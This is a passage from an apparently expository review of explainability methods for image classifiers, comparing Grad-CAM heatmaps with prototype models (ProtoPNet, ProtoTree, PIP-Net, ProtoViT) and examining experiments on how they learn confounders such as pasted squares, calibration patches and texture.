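The network's own confidence did better, with values from 0.61 to 0.69. Adding *E* to a confidence-based detector calibrated at the NIH never improved it by more than 0.011, and for the DenseNet it made the detector worse in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, findings with well-placed maps were wrong slightly *more* often at the NIH but right more often in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change, so it wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. Much of the change probably reflects which diseases the network reported at each hospital, because within single diseases the maps provided little information at either site.

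The mathematics of Grad-CAM helps to explain the poor result. DenseNet-121 averages its last grid over all positions before computing the class score *z*. If *M* is the heatmap before Grad-CAM discards negative values, *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid, and *b* is a constant, then

Σ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *H* · *W* · (*z* − *b*)

The map spreads the class score over the image. A confident mistake has a high score, so its map must show strong evidence somewhere. In these X-rays, that evidence was usually in the chest, as it was for correct findings. More than 97% of the DenseNet's maps for reported findings were at least as concentrated on the chest as an evenly spread map would be.

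Chapagai and colleagues measured errors rather than reliance on a confounder, and a network can make mistakes without one. Their measure also can't detect a confounder inside the chest. But a confounder learned at one hospital causes errors at another, where an auditor would most want a warning, and neither network's heatmaps provided a useful one. On this evidence, a single heatmap is still an inadequate check, even with a newer architecture.

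Researchers have changed how they search for confounders. Achara and colleagues criticise inspecting maps one by one for cues that people can see, and proposed OSCAR as an alternative. *RoentMod* (2025) also criticises the expert time that such inspection takes, and offers a model that edits chest X-rays so that researchers can run intervention tests instead. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps* keeps the heatmaps but divides each picture into labelled parts, then tabulates how much each kind of part matters across many pictures, so a watermark is counted as a watermark wherever it appears. In one test, the tables exposed reliance on a shortcut that had hardly any effect on accuracy, so the usual performance figures could have missed it.

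*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for confounders without a heatmap or a human inspector. It breaks a vision transformer's internal activity into concepts and estimates how strongly each concept contributes to each class. It then looks for concepts that a class depends on heavily but that rarely occur with it in less biased data. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, this method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Nobody had to suspect the feeder beforehand, and once it has been identified, anyone can erase it from a photograph and see whether the label changes.

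## How does a prototype model decide, and why might that help?

A heatmap method estimates which parts of a picture a finished classifier used to decide. A prototype model is a classifier built to decide in steps a person can follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* traces the approach to case-based reasoning, in which people solve a new problem by comparing it with ones they have already solved. The simplest such classifier finds the training pictures closest to a new one and takes a majority vote among their labels. It is slow because it measures the distance to every training picture, and the closest pictures may be poor examples of their class. Prototype methods learn a small set of typical cases and compare new pictures only with those.

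Chen and colleagues designed the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, to compare parts of images rather than whole photographs, since a bird's head may resemble one training picture and its wing another. Most later prototype models are variations on ProtoPNet.

### From a grid of cells to a class score

ProtoPNet starts from a standard convolutional network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. Chen and colleagues added two small layers, and the resulting network turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with *D* numbers in each cell (*D* is 128, 256 or 512). A prototype is also a list of *D* numbers, so the model can measure the distance between a prototype and any cell. Every class has ten prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset of 200 bird species.

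For a cell *z* and a prototype *p*, the model computes

*d*² = (*z*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *p*₂)² + … + (*z*_D − *p*_D)²

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and the small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is exact. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21. The similarity falls to 2.40 at *d*² = 0.1, 0.69 at *d*² = 1 and 0.10 at *d*² = 10, so a prototype that resembles nothing in the picture adds almost nothing.

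The 49 similarities for one prototype form its similarity map. The model keeps only the highest of them, *g*ⱼ, which measures how strongly prototype *j* is present anywhere in the picture. The score for class *k* is a weighted sum over all the prototypes:

*S*ₖ = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ · *g*ⱼ

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a head prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. The explanation lists such matches in rows, each showing the matching part of the photograph, the prototype, the similarity and the weight. The weighted similarities add up to the class score.

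### A gull on a lake

A made-up model with two classes and two prototypes per class shows what this means for confounders. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and the model is given a picture of a gull on a lake.

| Class | Prototype | *d*² of the closest cell | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Beak | 1 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird | Water | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Landbird | Beak | 0.5 | 1.10 |
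| Landbird | Trees | 10 | 0.10 |

The model chooses "waterbird" by a score of 3.09 to 1.19. Water supplies about 78% of the winning score, and the explanation lists it as the largest contribution, next to a picture of water. Someone who reads the list would know that the model relies on the lake.

Comparing the rows for both classes shows that the water determined the label, because "landbird" would have scored higher on the beaks alone, 1.10 to 0.69. The waterbird rows on their own don't show this, just as a heatmap for one class may not show what distinguishes it from another.

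The list can also be used to predict the result of an intervention test. If someone pastes the gull onto a forest, *d*² might rise to 10 for the water prototype and fall to 0.1 for the tree prototype. "Landbird" would then win by 3.50 to 0.79. This assumes that the cell over the beak keeps its values when the background changes, which is doubtful in a network whose cells depend on most of the picture.

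To measure how much the score depends on the lake, a tester has to replace the whole lake. Painting over only the best-matching patch of water would not lower the score by that patch's full similarity of 2.40, because the lake fills many cells and the model would use the next-best one. If that cell had a *d*² of 0.11, the score would fall by only 0.09.

### How training chooses the prototypes

Nobody picks the prototypes by hand. Chen and colleagues train the model in three stages. In the opening stage, the network and the prototypes change together to minimise

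classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two extra terms, each averaged over the *n* training pictures:

Clst = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [smallest *d*² between a cell of picture *i* and a prototype of its own class]

Sep = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [smallest *d*² between a cell of picture *i* and a prototype of another class]

The clustering loss, Clst, is low when every picture has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss, Sep, has a minus sign, so it is low when pictures are far from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, the weight between a prototype and its own class is fixed at 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other class is fixed at −0.5. Matching a sparrow prototype therefore lowers a gull picture's "gull" score, which pushes the network to keep gull pictures away from sparrow prototypes.

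The second stage is projection. The prototypes have so far been free to take any values, and may correspond to nothing in a real photograph. Projection replaces each one with the closest cell from any training picture of its class:

*p*ⱼ ← the cell *z* with the smallest distance to *p*ⱼ, among all cells of training pictures of that class

From then on, the prototype is exactly what the network computes at one place in one real photograph.

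Moving the prototypes could change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that it doesn't, under certain conditions, for pictures that the model already classified correctly by a wide enough margin. The moves have to be small, and the theorem assumes weights of 0 between classes. With *m* prototypes per class, and a number δ between 0 and 1 that limits the size of the moves, each class score shifts in the harmful direction by at most

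*m* · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

The label is safe if the two highest scores are at least twice that far apart. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is at least about 13.9. The woodpecker's head and wing together contributed only about 10.9, so the theorem probably leaves many pictures without a guarantee. It still explains why the clustering loss matters, since prototypes already close to real cells barely have to move.

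The last stage of training changes only the weights between prototypes and classes. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights between a prototype and classes other than its own pushes them from −0.5 towards 0. This removes most reasoning of the form "it is a gull because it doesn't look like a sparrow", which is hard for a person to check.

The design sacrifices little accuracy. Across six base networks on CUB, ProtoPNet scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 points above the same network without prototypes. But these figures come from photographs cropped to the bird, which removes much of the background. On full photographs, the three ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues tested scored 72.7% to 75.7%, which is 4.4 to 5.8 points lower than on cropped ones.

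Neither extra loss discourages a confounder. The clustering loss is low if some cell in each waterbird picture is close to a waterbird prototype, and 95% of the waterbird pictures in Waterbirds contain water. The separation loss penalises a waterbird prototype for matching landbird pictures, but only 5% of those contain water. It would penalise an eye prototype much more, because every landbird has an eye. The losses therefore discourage features that all classes share, but not features that predict the label, whether those are webbed feet or lakes.

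Chen and colleagues describe an automatic way to remove background prototypes. They found that when a prototype's closest training patches come from several classes, it usually represents background, and the model can drop it. This would remove a prototype of sky that appears behind many species, but keep one of a lake that appears almost only behind waterbirds.

### How a prototype becomes a picture

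A prototype is a list of numbers, so Chen and colleagues display it as part of the training photograph it came from. To choose that part, they compute a 7 by 7 map of the photograph's similarity to the prototype and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, filling in values between the cells. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map. For a new photograph, they make a map in the same way and overlay it in colour to show where the prototype matched.

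Five per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph is about 2,500 pixels, roughly a square 50 pixels wide if they lie together. Carmichael and colleagues call the resulting pictures misleading because that area is far smaller than a cell's receptive field.

### Three claims in favour of prototypes

Rudin, a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, and her collaborators have made most of the case for prototypes over heatmaps. It contains three claims that are easy to run together:

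- The similarity scores are the decision itself, not an approximation of it.
- A person can inspect the full list of prototypes without having a picture that contains the confounder.
- Each prototype is tied to a real training example.

If the explanation shows the same scores that determine the decision, no separate procedure can introduce an error. Rudin describes the prototypes and their weighted similarities as "the actual computations of the model". When the explanation gives the water prototype 2.40 points, those points went into the class score. This guards against false alarms like the one on BlockMNIST, where the gradient highlighted a square that the network ignored. It also guards against misses, where the model matches a water prototype but the explanation method fails to report it.

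That protection covers only the last steps of the model, from the grid to the class score. The network that turns the photograph into the grid is as hard to interpret as any other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* allows for this and requires only that a person can check by eye that the model has found the feature it reports. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, call such models "gray-box" classifiers. The full explanation of one picture in CUB also has 2,000 rows, so a display of the top few omits part of the decision.

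Like a prototype model, an ordinary ResNet-50 computes each class score as an exact weighted sum of features, and anyone can print the terms. But there is no reliable way to tell what each of the ResNet's features stands for. Chen and colleagues point out that one could look up the training patches that activate a feature most strongly, but those patches would play no part in the model's computation. In ProtoPNet, projection makes the patches part of the computation. A prototype model's exact sum is therefore only as useful as the link between each prototype and its picture.

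Inspecting the whole list of prototypes protects against a gap in the auditor's test pictures, such as a handful of horse photographs that happen to lack the source tag. If a prototype model had stored the tag as a prototype, the tag would be in the list whichever pictures the auditor had. This might work in general because, as Bontempelli and colleagues explain, a confounder can affect the output only through the prototypes.

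Inspecting the prototypes can miss a confounder, because a confounder can affect how well a prototype matches without appearing in the prototype's picture. If all the waterbird photographs are slightly brighter, every cell may carry a trace of that brightness, and a prototype that looks like a beak could match better in bright pictures. The list of prototypes would have no entry for brightness. Inspection is therefore most promising for confounders that occupy their own region of the image, such as tags, watermarks and lakes. Even then, the auditor has to recognise the problem and stay attentive through up to 2,000 patches.

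The link to a real training example protects against explanations that have no definite meaning. An earlier network by Li and colleagues (2018) stored prototypes of whole pictures and used a second network, a decoder, to draw them. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder worked poorly on natural photographs. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) that a prototype without projection or some equivalent is just an arbitrary list of numbers. Showing the closest training patch doesn't help, because that patch can still be far from the prototype. A picture of a beak might then illustrate a prototype that responds mainly to something else.

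A real example narrows down what the prototype means, though a picture of a white breast could still stand for a shape or a colour. The auditor can compare other patches that match the same prototype to see what they have in common, which a single heatmap doesn't allow.

A prototype model can still learn a confounder even if all three claims are true, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists prototypes of text in medical images among unsolved problems.

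### Shorter lists and clearer prototypes

Later designs mostly try to make one of these claims hold better in practice. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, tackled the length of the list. Their model, ProtoTree, arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, with one at each branching point. It finds the cell closest to the prototype, at distance *d*, and sends the picture to the right with probability

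*e*^(−*d*)

and to the left otherwise. With the distances from the gull example, a beak prototype (*d* = 1) would send 37% of the picture's weight to the right, and a water prototype (*d* = 0.32) would send 73%. Each end point of the tree holds a probability for every class, and the model averages these according to how much weight arrives at each.

After training, Nauta and colleagues removed branches that didn't help distinguish classes, which left about 202 prototypes in a tree for the 200 bird species. Projection had almost no effect on accuracy, because the prototypes were already very close to real cells. Following only the most probable path gave 82.19% accuracy, against 82.20% for the full average over all paths, so a path of about eight prototypes accounts for nearly every decision. An auditor can print and read the whole tree. In one tree, a prototype showing a green leaf separated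 gray catbirds from black terns.

The drawback of the short list is that each prototype may not stand for a single thing. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) took the ten pictures that best matched each prototype and measured how often the matching patches contained the same part of the bird. On test pictures, this measure, called purity, was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and only 0.14 for ProtoTree. A prototype that matches heads in some pictures and wings in others is a poor guide to what the model uses, even if the tree shows its score faithfully.

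They illustrate the problem using clip-art scenes in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's training encourages the model to use the same prototypes for pictures of the same class, so it could end up with a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. Similarly, with a confounder, a waterbird prototype could match beaks in some pictures and lakes in others. If projection happened to pick a beak, the list of prototypes would look fine even though the prototype also matches lakes.

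In PIP-Net, each feature map of the network is itself a prototype, so there are no stored lists of numbers to compare with the grid. At every cell, the values across all the maps are positive and add up to 1, so a higher value for one prototype leaves less for the others. The highest value in a map, between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly that prototype is present. The class score is a weighted sum of these highest values, with no negative weights and most weights at zero.

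Before PIP-Net learns any labels, it goes through a stage that teaches it to treat similar-looking patches alike. The researchers make two altered versions of each picture, for example by changing the colours slightly, and minimise

−(1/*HW*) Σ log(*z*′ · *z*″)

where *z*′ and *z*″ are the values at the same cell in the two versions, and *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid. The loss reaches zero only if both versions assign the cell entirely to the same prototype. A further term makes sure that the model uses all its prototypes, since assigning every cell to a single one would also give a loss of zero.

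PIP-Net reached a purity of 0.93 on test pictures with a ConvNeXt network and 0.65 with a ResNet-50. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree also used ResNets in the comparison, so part of the higher figure is due to the newer network. High purity makes a list of prototypes easier to trust, but it doesn't mean the prototypes show birds rather than backgrounds. Nauta and colleagues mention that some prototypes might stand for tree leaves or human skin.

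PIP-Net has no prototype vectors to project, so its prototypes lack the exact link to a training example that ProtoPNet's have. Instead, each prototype is illustrated with the training patches that activate it most. This is less of a concern than in the models that Ma and colleagues criticise, because PIP-Net's activations can't exceed 1, so a patch that scores close to 1 is about the best example possible.

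ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, adds prototypes to a vision transformer and keeps projection. They note that ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer design, omitted projection because it lowered accuracy, probably since the prototypes weren't close to any real patch. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four small pieces. The model matches each piece to a different patch of the picture, keeps the matched patches next to each other, and adds up the similarities. Training removes pieces that don't fit with the rest. A prototype can therefore follow the shape of a wing, whereas ProtoPNet's rectangle might also include some of the water behind it.

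A transformer divides the picture into patches from the start, so ProtoViT can display the exact patches it matched without enlarging a map. But the transformer mixes information from the whole picture into each patch, and ProtoViT also subtracts a summary of the whole picture from each patch before comparing it with the prototypes, so the background can influence every score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the displayed patch may not show what a prototype has learned.

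| | Prototypes for 200 bird species | Prototypes used for one picture | Projected onto a training patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| ProtoTree | about 202 | about 8 | Yes |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | about 495 | about 10 | No |
| ProtoViT | 2,000, with up to four pieces each | 2,000 | Yes |

### Prototype models in 2025 and 2026

The original design remains in use. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, describe ProtoPNets as the dominant kind of interpretable model in computer vision for high-stakes uses. Their version has the same three steps and sets the weights between a prototype and other classes to exactly zero. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, apply projected prototypes to heart recordings and audio. They learn the prototypes from unlabelled data, assign them to classes, and only then project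 them onto real examples.

*OPAL* (2026), a successor to PIP-Net, credits it with prototypes that correspond to consistent, meaningful patches. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which also builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter prototypes with unclear meanings, so a high purity score may not guarantee that people understand a prototype.

Much recent work uses large pretrained vision models. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, group the features such a model computes for each class and use the groups as prototypes. Song and colleagues object that these prototypes are averages, not projected back onto training examples. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation to guide prototype learning, and *DisParQ* (2026) looks for part concepts in vision foundation models without labels. *ProtoQuant*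 (2026) is intended for general image classification as well as the usual tasks of identifying bird species and car models.

Some researchers now add prototypes to a classifier after training. *OPAL* describes two such methods, both of which leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. One breaks the final layer down into part prototypes, and the other, EPIC, rearranges the network's last features with a reversible transformation. This transformation loses no information, so the explanation could in principle be exact even though it was added after training. An auditor can therefore conclude little from the label "prototype model", and it is worth checking separately whether the scores add up to the decision, whether the list is complete and short enough to read, and whether each picture shows what the model compares.

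## Do prototype models learn confounders too?

Prototype models do learn confounders. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on prototype models and concluded that early versions tend to learn prototypes of the background because of biases in the training data, and that medical versions learn many irrelevant prototypes. The case for prototype models can still hold if the confounder appears as a prototype that someone would recognise.

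Some prototype models have clearly learned confounders. Bontempelli and colleagues show that a planted blue square became a prototype for the crested auklet, a seabird, and Donnelly and colleagues could confirm by eye that their model had learned prototypes of planted orange patches. An experiment with traffic signs gave a much less clear result.

### A yellow square on the stop signs

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) used video frames filmed from a moving car, sorted into five kinds of traffic sign. They pasted a yellow square, like a sticky note, onto the bottom of stop signs. One training set had the square on every stop sign, another on half and another on a fifth. They trained a ProtoPNet on each set, with a ResNet-34 backbone and ten prototypes per class, and tested each model on stop signs with and without the square.

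| Stop signs with the square in training | Accuracy with the square | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 6.5% |
| Half | 100% | 94.6% |
| A fifth | 99.7% | 95.8% |

Without the yellow square, the model trained with it always present scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. Despite this heavy reliance on the square, none of the model's ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked it. Prototypes 6 and 8 looked as if they might cover part of it.

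Gautam and colleagues then removed the stop-sign prototypes one at a time and in pairs. Accuracy on signs with the square fell only when they removed prototype 6 or 8, and fell most when they removed both. Finally, they refitted the last layer's weights for the remaining prototypes.

| Model trained with the square on every stop sign | Accuracy with the square | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
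| Original | 100% | 6.5% |
| Prototypes 6 and 8 removed | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Last layer then refitted | 88.8% | 38.2% |

The remaining prototypes must already have carried information about the square, although the two that were removed had seemed to account for most of the problem. Refitting after the removal brought accuracy back to 88.8% on signs with the square but didn't improve it on signs without one. If the new weights had only made the model more likely to answer "stop", accuracy on clean signs would have risen too. This result is the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on how prototypes are displayed.

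Removing two stop-sign prototypes raised accuracy on clean stop signs from 6.5% to 38.2%, although removing evidence for a class should normally lower its score. Under ProtoPNet's formula, accuracy can rise this way only if the two prototypes together added more to some other class's score than to the score for "stop". The paper doesn't explain why they would.

In the model trained with the square on half the signs, prototypes 4 and 9 seemed to correspond to the square. Removing them left accuracy at 100% with the square and lowered it from 94.6% to 93.0% without it. The 100% alone is weak evidence, because this model could recognise most stop signs without the square. But the gap between the two accuracies was 5.4 percentage points before the removal, 7.0 after it and 5.5 after refitting, so the square still helped the model about as much as before.

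Gautam and colleagues used their own sharper patch display and found that all ten of this model's stop-sign prototypes marked the square, some more strongly than others. That display is a kind of post-hoc heatmap, and heatmaps can mark a bright square with crisp edges whether or not it affects the classification. The refitting result comes from the other model, but it makes the finding easier to believe.

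The same researchers trained a ProtoPNet on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where some of the horse pictures carry a source tag. Here the tag came closer to having its own prototype. The ordinary display for one horse prototype covered the lower left corner of the picture, which contained both the tag and some grass, so a reader could not tell which mattered. The sharper display highlighted the tag. Other prototypes matched the horse's mouth, its legs or a rider. Gautam and colleagues did not cut the tag out of the pictures, so it is unclear how much the model relied on it.

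### How a confounder can stay off the list

A confounder can affect the output only through the prototypes, but its influence can pass through many of them, a little through each.

Suppose a model has ten stop-sign prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and their pictures show letters, corners and red borders. Adding the yellow square changes the values in nearby cells, which lowers *d*² for the closest match to each prototype from 1 to 0.5. Each similarity rises from 0.69 to 1.10, so the score for "stop" rises by about 4.05. A single prototype dedicated to the square would add only 2.30, even if *d*² for its closest match fell from 10 to 0.1. The square can therefore affect the score more through the ten prototypes than through one of its own, even if none of their pictures shows it.

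ProtoPNet's training does nothing to stop a prototype from mixing a stop sign's letters with the square below them. A cell over the letters has a large receptive field, so its values can also depend on the square. When every stop sign has the square, nothing in the training pictures teaches the network to separate the two. Projection doesn't separate them either, because it can only choose a cell from stop-sign photographs, all of which contain the square, and that cell's values may reflect it.

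Finding no recognisable confounder among the prototypes is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't learned one, though finding one is a useful warning. An auditor who looked through the ten stop-sign prototypes and saw only signs would have approved a model that failed on 93.5% of ordinary stop signs.

### Coloured patches in skin photographs

PIP-Net gave a more encouraging result on medical images. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained it on photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Coloured, elliptical calibration patches appear in half of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones.

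The trained model used 119 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it matched overlapped a coloured patch, and 43 prototypes qualified. The training pictures that illustrate these 43 clearly show the patches. To test whether the model relied on the patches, the researchers pasted coloured patches into malignant pictures, then repeated the test with the weights of the patch-related prototypes set to zero.

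| Test pictures | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, coloured patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign without patches | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Adding a coloured patch made the original model call most malignant lesions benign, a problem hidden by its overall accuracy of 94.1%. With the prototypes disabled, adding a patch lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points instead of 57.9. Nearly all of the model's reliance on patches must therefore have come through prototypes that a person could recognise, as advocates of prototype models hope.

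The model also relied on other evidence. In benign pictures with patches, disabling the prototypes cut the average number of matches per picture from 13.6 to 2.6, but the model still classified almost all of these pictures correctly.

The test was easier than a real audit, though. Nauta and colleagues chose this dataset because researchers already knew about the patches, and they used existing outlines of the patches to pick out the prototypes. They argue that someone could pick them out by hand, since there are only 119 prototypes to check. That seems plausible for bright elliptical patches on skin, but less so for a subtler confounder.

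They also didn't refit the last layer, the step that undid the repair on the stop signs, and suggest it only as future work. In a master's thesis on PIP-Net, *Look at this, not that!*, Fobbe (2023) reports that resetting and retraining the classification layer reduced reliance on shortcuts once the shortcut prototypes were known. The same strategy did not get the model to focus on medically relevant regions. So refitting doesn't always bring a confounder back, at least in PIP-Net.

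PIP-Net may do better than ProtoPNet here because it groups image patches by appearance before it is given any labels. A coloured ellipse can then get its own prototypes before training on labels can mix it with features of a benign lesion. But PIP-Net's data also made the task easier. Half of the benign pictures had no coloured ellipse, so the model had to learn something else about them, whereas the worst stop-sign model was trained only on stop signs with the square. Because the two studies differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which one made the difference.

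### Hips, ankles and rotated text

Nauta and colleagues' study of hip X-rays is closer to a real audit, because they found the suspected shortcut by looking through the prototypes. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 matched only one view of the hip. The hospital takes that view in the emergency room when patients can't move, but not in routine outpatient examinations. Patients who can't move are much more likely to have a broken hip.

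Recognising the pattern in the prototypes took medical knowledge. A small patch of bone doesn't show that an X-ray came from the emergency room. Some of the full images show the edge of the bed, but a reader would still need to know how the hospital works to see the problem.

When the researchers disabled the 20 prototypes, about half of the X-rays with that view scored zero, so PIP-Net gave no answer for them. Nauta and colleagues conclude that the model had classified some of these images by the view alone. This evidence is weaker than that from the pasted patches, because a fracture looks different from another angle. A genuine fracture prototype might also match only that view, and disabling it would remove real evidence. Scores for unbroken hips X-rayed from the same view would help show which explanation is right.

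Another important hip prototype always matched the same spot on the bone. In some X-rays the fracture was there, and in others it was higher up. Even with a trauma surgeon's help, Nauta and colleagues could not tell whether the prototype was a sign of the fracture or a shortcut.

Other suspected confounders were easier to recognise. In a public collection of bone X-rays, a prototype of rotated text counted towards "normal". In a set of ankle X-rays, a prototype of casts and splints counted towards "fracture", which revealed that the data included follow-up images the researchers had meant to exclude. The researchers did not edit the images to measure how much the model relied on either cue.

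A prototype that shows an artefact can also be harmless. PIP-Net learned prototypes for markers, tags and background during the training stage without labels, but they ended up with no weight for any class. A reader who saw only their pictures would wrongly conclude that the model uses them to classify, so the weights need checking too.

### Texture instead of shape

Texture covers the whole object, so it is harder to isolate in a prototype than a square or a tag. A classifier that identifies objects by their texture will fail when the surface changes.

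In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ten ImageNet categories and tested them on pictures that combine one thing's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In 300 of the pictures, the texture came from one of the ten categories and the shape from a category outside them. The networks had no correct answer available, so the researchers counted how often they named the texture. In another 450 pictures, both categories were among the ten, so the networks could have named the shape.

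Their full method combines prototypes with a texture penalty. During training, each picture is either left alone, blurred, speckled with noise or altered in colour, and a small extra network tries to tell which from the main network's features. The main network's weights θ then change by

θ ← θ + α · λ · ∂*L*/∂θ

where *L* is the extra network's loss, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary training has a minus sign here. The plus sign pushes the main network to discard the fine detail that would give the alteration away.

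| | Unknown shape: named the texture | Both known: named the texture | Both known: named the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 70.3% | 55.1% | 19.1% |
| Prototypes, no penalty | 73.4% | 62.8% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 with penalty | 56.7% | 48.2% | 19.1% |
| Prototypes with penalty (full method) | 40.5% | 29.7% | 29.8% |

Prototypes without the penalty did not protect against confounding. The evidence is too weak to conclude that they made it worse, because the plain ResNet-50 figure comes from a single run and the prototype results varied by about two points between runs.

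The version without the penalty was also only an early checkpoint of the full method. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues saved it after ten rounds of training with the backbone, the ResNet-50 underneath the prototypes, frozen at its ImageNet weights. They then trained the full method for up to 30 more rounds and let the backbone change. The drop from 73.4% to 40.5% therefore combines the effects of the penalty and the further training, and a fully trained prototype network without the penalty might score differently from either. The penalty also helped the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that it accounts for at least some of the improvement. Even the full method identified the shape in fewer than a third of the pictures where it could have.

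The paper doesn't examine whether a person could have spotted the reliance on texture in the prototypes, and there are reasons to doubt that they could. This model averages each prototype's similarity over the best-matching half of the grid, so no single patch represents the match. Elhadri and colleagues also point out that even an ordinary prototype match doesn't show whether the model compared shape, colour or texture.

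### Where the confounder enters the network

The frozen checkpoint suggests why prototypes don't prevent confounding. A prototype layer compares the values that the network beneath it produces, so if those values mostly describe texture, the prototypes will too. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet's network and prototypes together on the same labelled pictures. If a yellow square predicts the label, training rewards the network for encoding the square and the prototypes for matching cells that contain it.

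In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured where this happens in ordinary classifiers. They made two versions of each dataset, a clean one in which the confounder did not predict the label and a skewed one in which it matched the label in nearly every picture. Training a ResNet-18 on skewed instead of clean Waterbirds pictures raised its error on clean test pictures from 2.1% to 18.2%.

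To divide up that increase, they built hybrids in which some layers learned from clean pictures and the rest from skewed ones. If *f* stands for the lower layers and *c* for the final layer, they define

encoding by *f* = error(*c* skewed, *f* skewed) − error(*c* skewed, *f* clean)

forgetting by *f* = error(*c* clean, *f* skewed) − error(*c* clean, *f* clean)

Encoding measures how much the lower layers lead the final layer to use the confounder, and forgetting measures how much useful information about the bird the lower layers lose. Tsoy and Konstantinov split each network into six blocks and moved the dividing line up one block at a time. The table gives each block's share of the total increase in error for ResNet-18. The watermark was a small handwritten digit in the corner of an everyday photograph.

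| Block | Watermark: encoding | Watermark: forgetting | Background: encoding | Background: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the picture) | 2.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.9% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 1.8% | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 2.0% | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 67.0% |

The final layer added almost nothing to encoding. When the lower layers had learned from clean pictures, a final layer trained on skewed ones made hardly any extra mistakes. No single block accounted for the rest, and the other three types of network showed the same broad pattern. The final layer had a larger share for faces, up to 17.5%, where hair colour was correlated with gender.

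The study did not include prototype models, but ProtoPNet uses the same kind of convolutional layers and places its prototypes just above them. The grid those layers produce probably already contains information about the confounder. This fits the stop-sign result, in which the remaining prototypes still held plenty of information about the square after two were removed.

The forgetting figures suggest why refitting failed there. The lower layers of the skewed Waterbirds network still held most of the information needed to recognise the birds, and retraining only the final layer on clean pictures would have cut the error from 18.2% to roughly 7%. That repair requires clean pictures. If Gautam and colleagues refitted on their original training set, in which every stop sign had the square, training would still have rewarded weights that favoured prototypes responding to the square.

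A prototype model built on layers trained with clean data would probably be safer, but it could score worse on the usual accuracy test. On test pictures in which the watermark always matched the label, a ResNet-18 with clean lower layers and a skewed final layer had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 0.3% for the fully confounded network.

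## Does the displayed patch show what the prototype responds to?

The model that Gautam and colleagues trained on stop signs relied heavily on a yellow square, yet none of its ten stop-sign pictures clearly showed one. A prototype's picture can mislead in two ways. It can show the wrong part of the image, because the numbers in a grid cell may depend on pixels far from the displayed patch. Even when it shows the right part, a person may misjudge what the model would match to it, because the model compares lists of numbers, and two patches with similar numbers need not look alike to a person.

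### A small patch for a large receptive field

Suppose a beak prototype best matches the cell in the third column and second row of a 7 by 7 grid. That cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the photograph, and the display centres its colour on that square. But the cell's receptive field covers more than half of the photograph in a VGG-16 network and all of it in a ResNet-50. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

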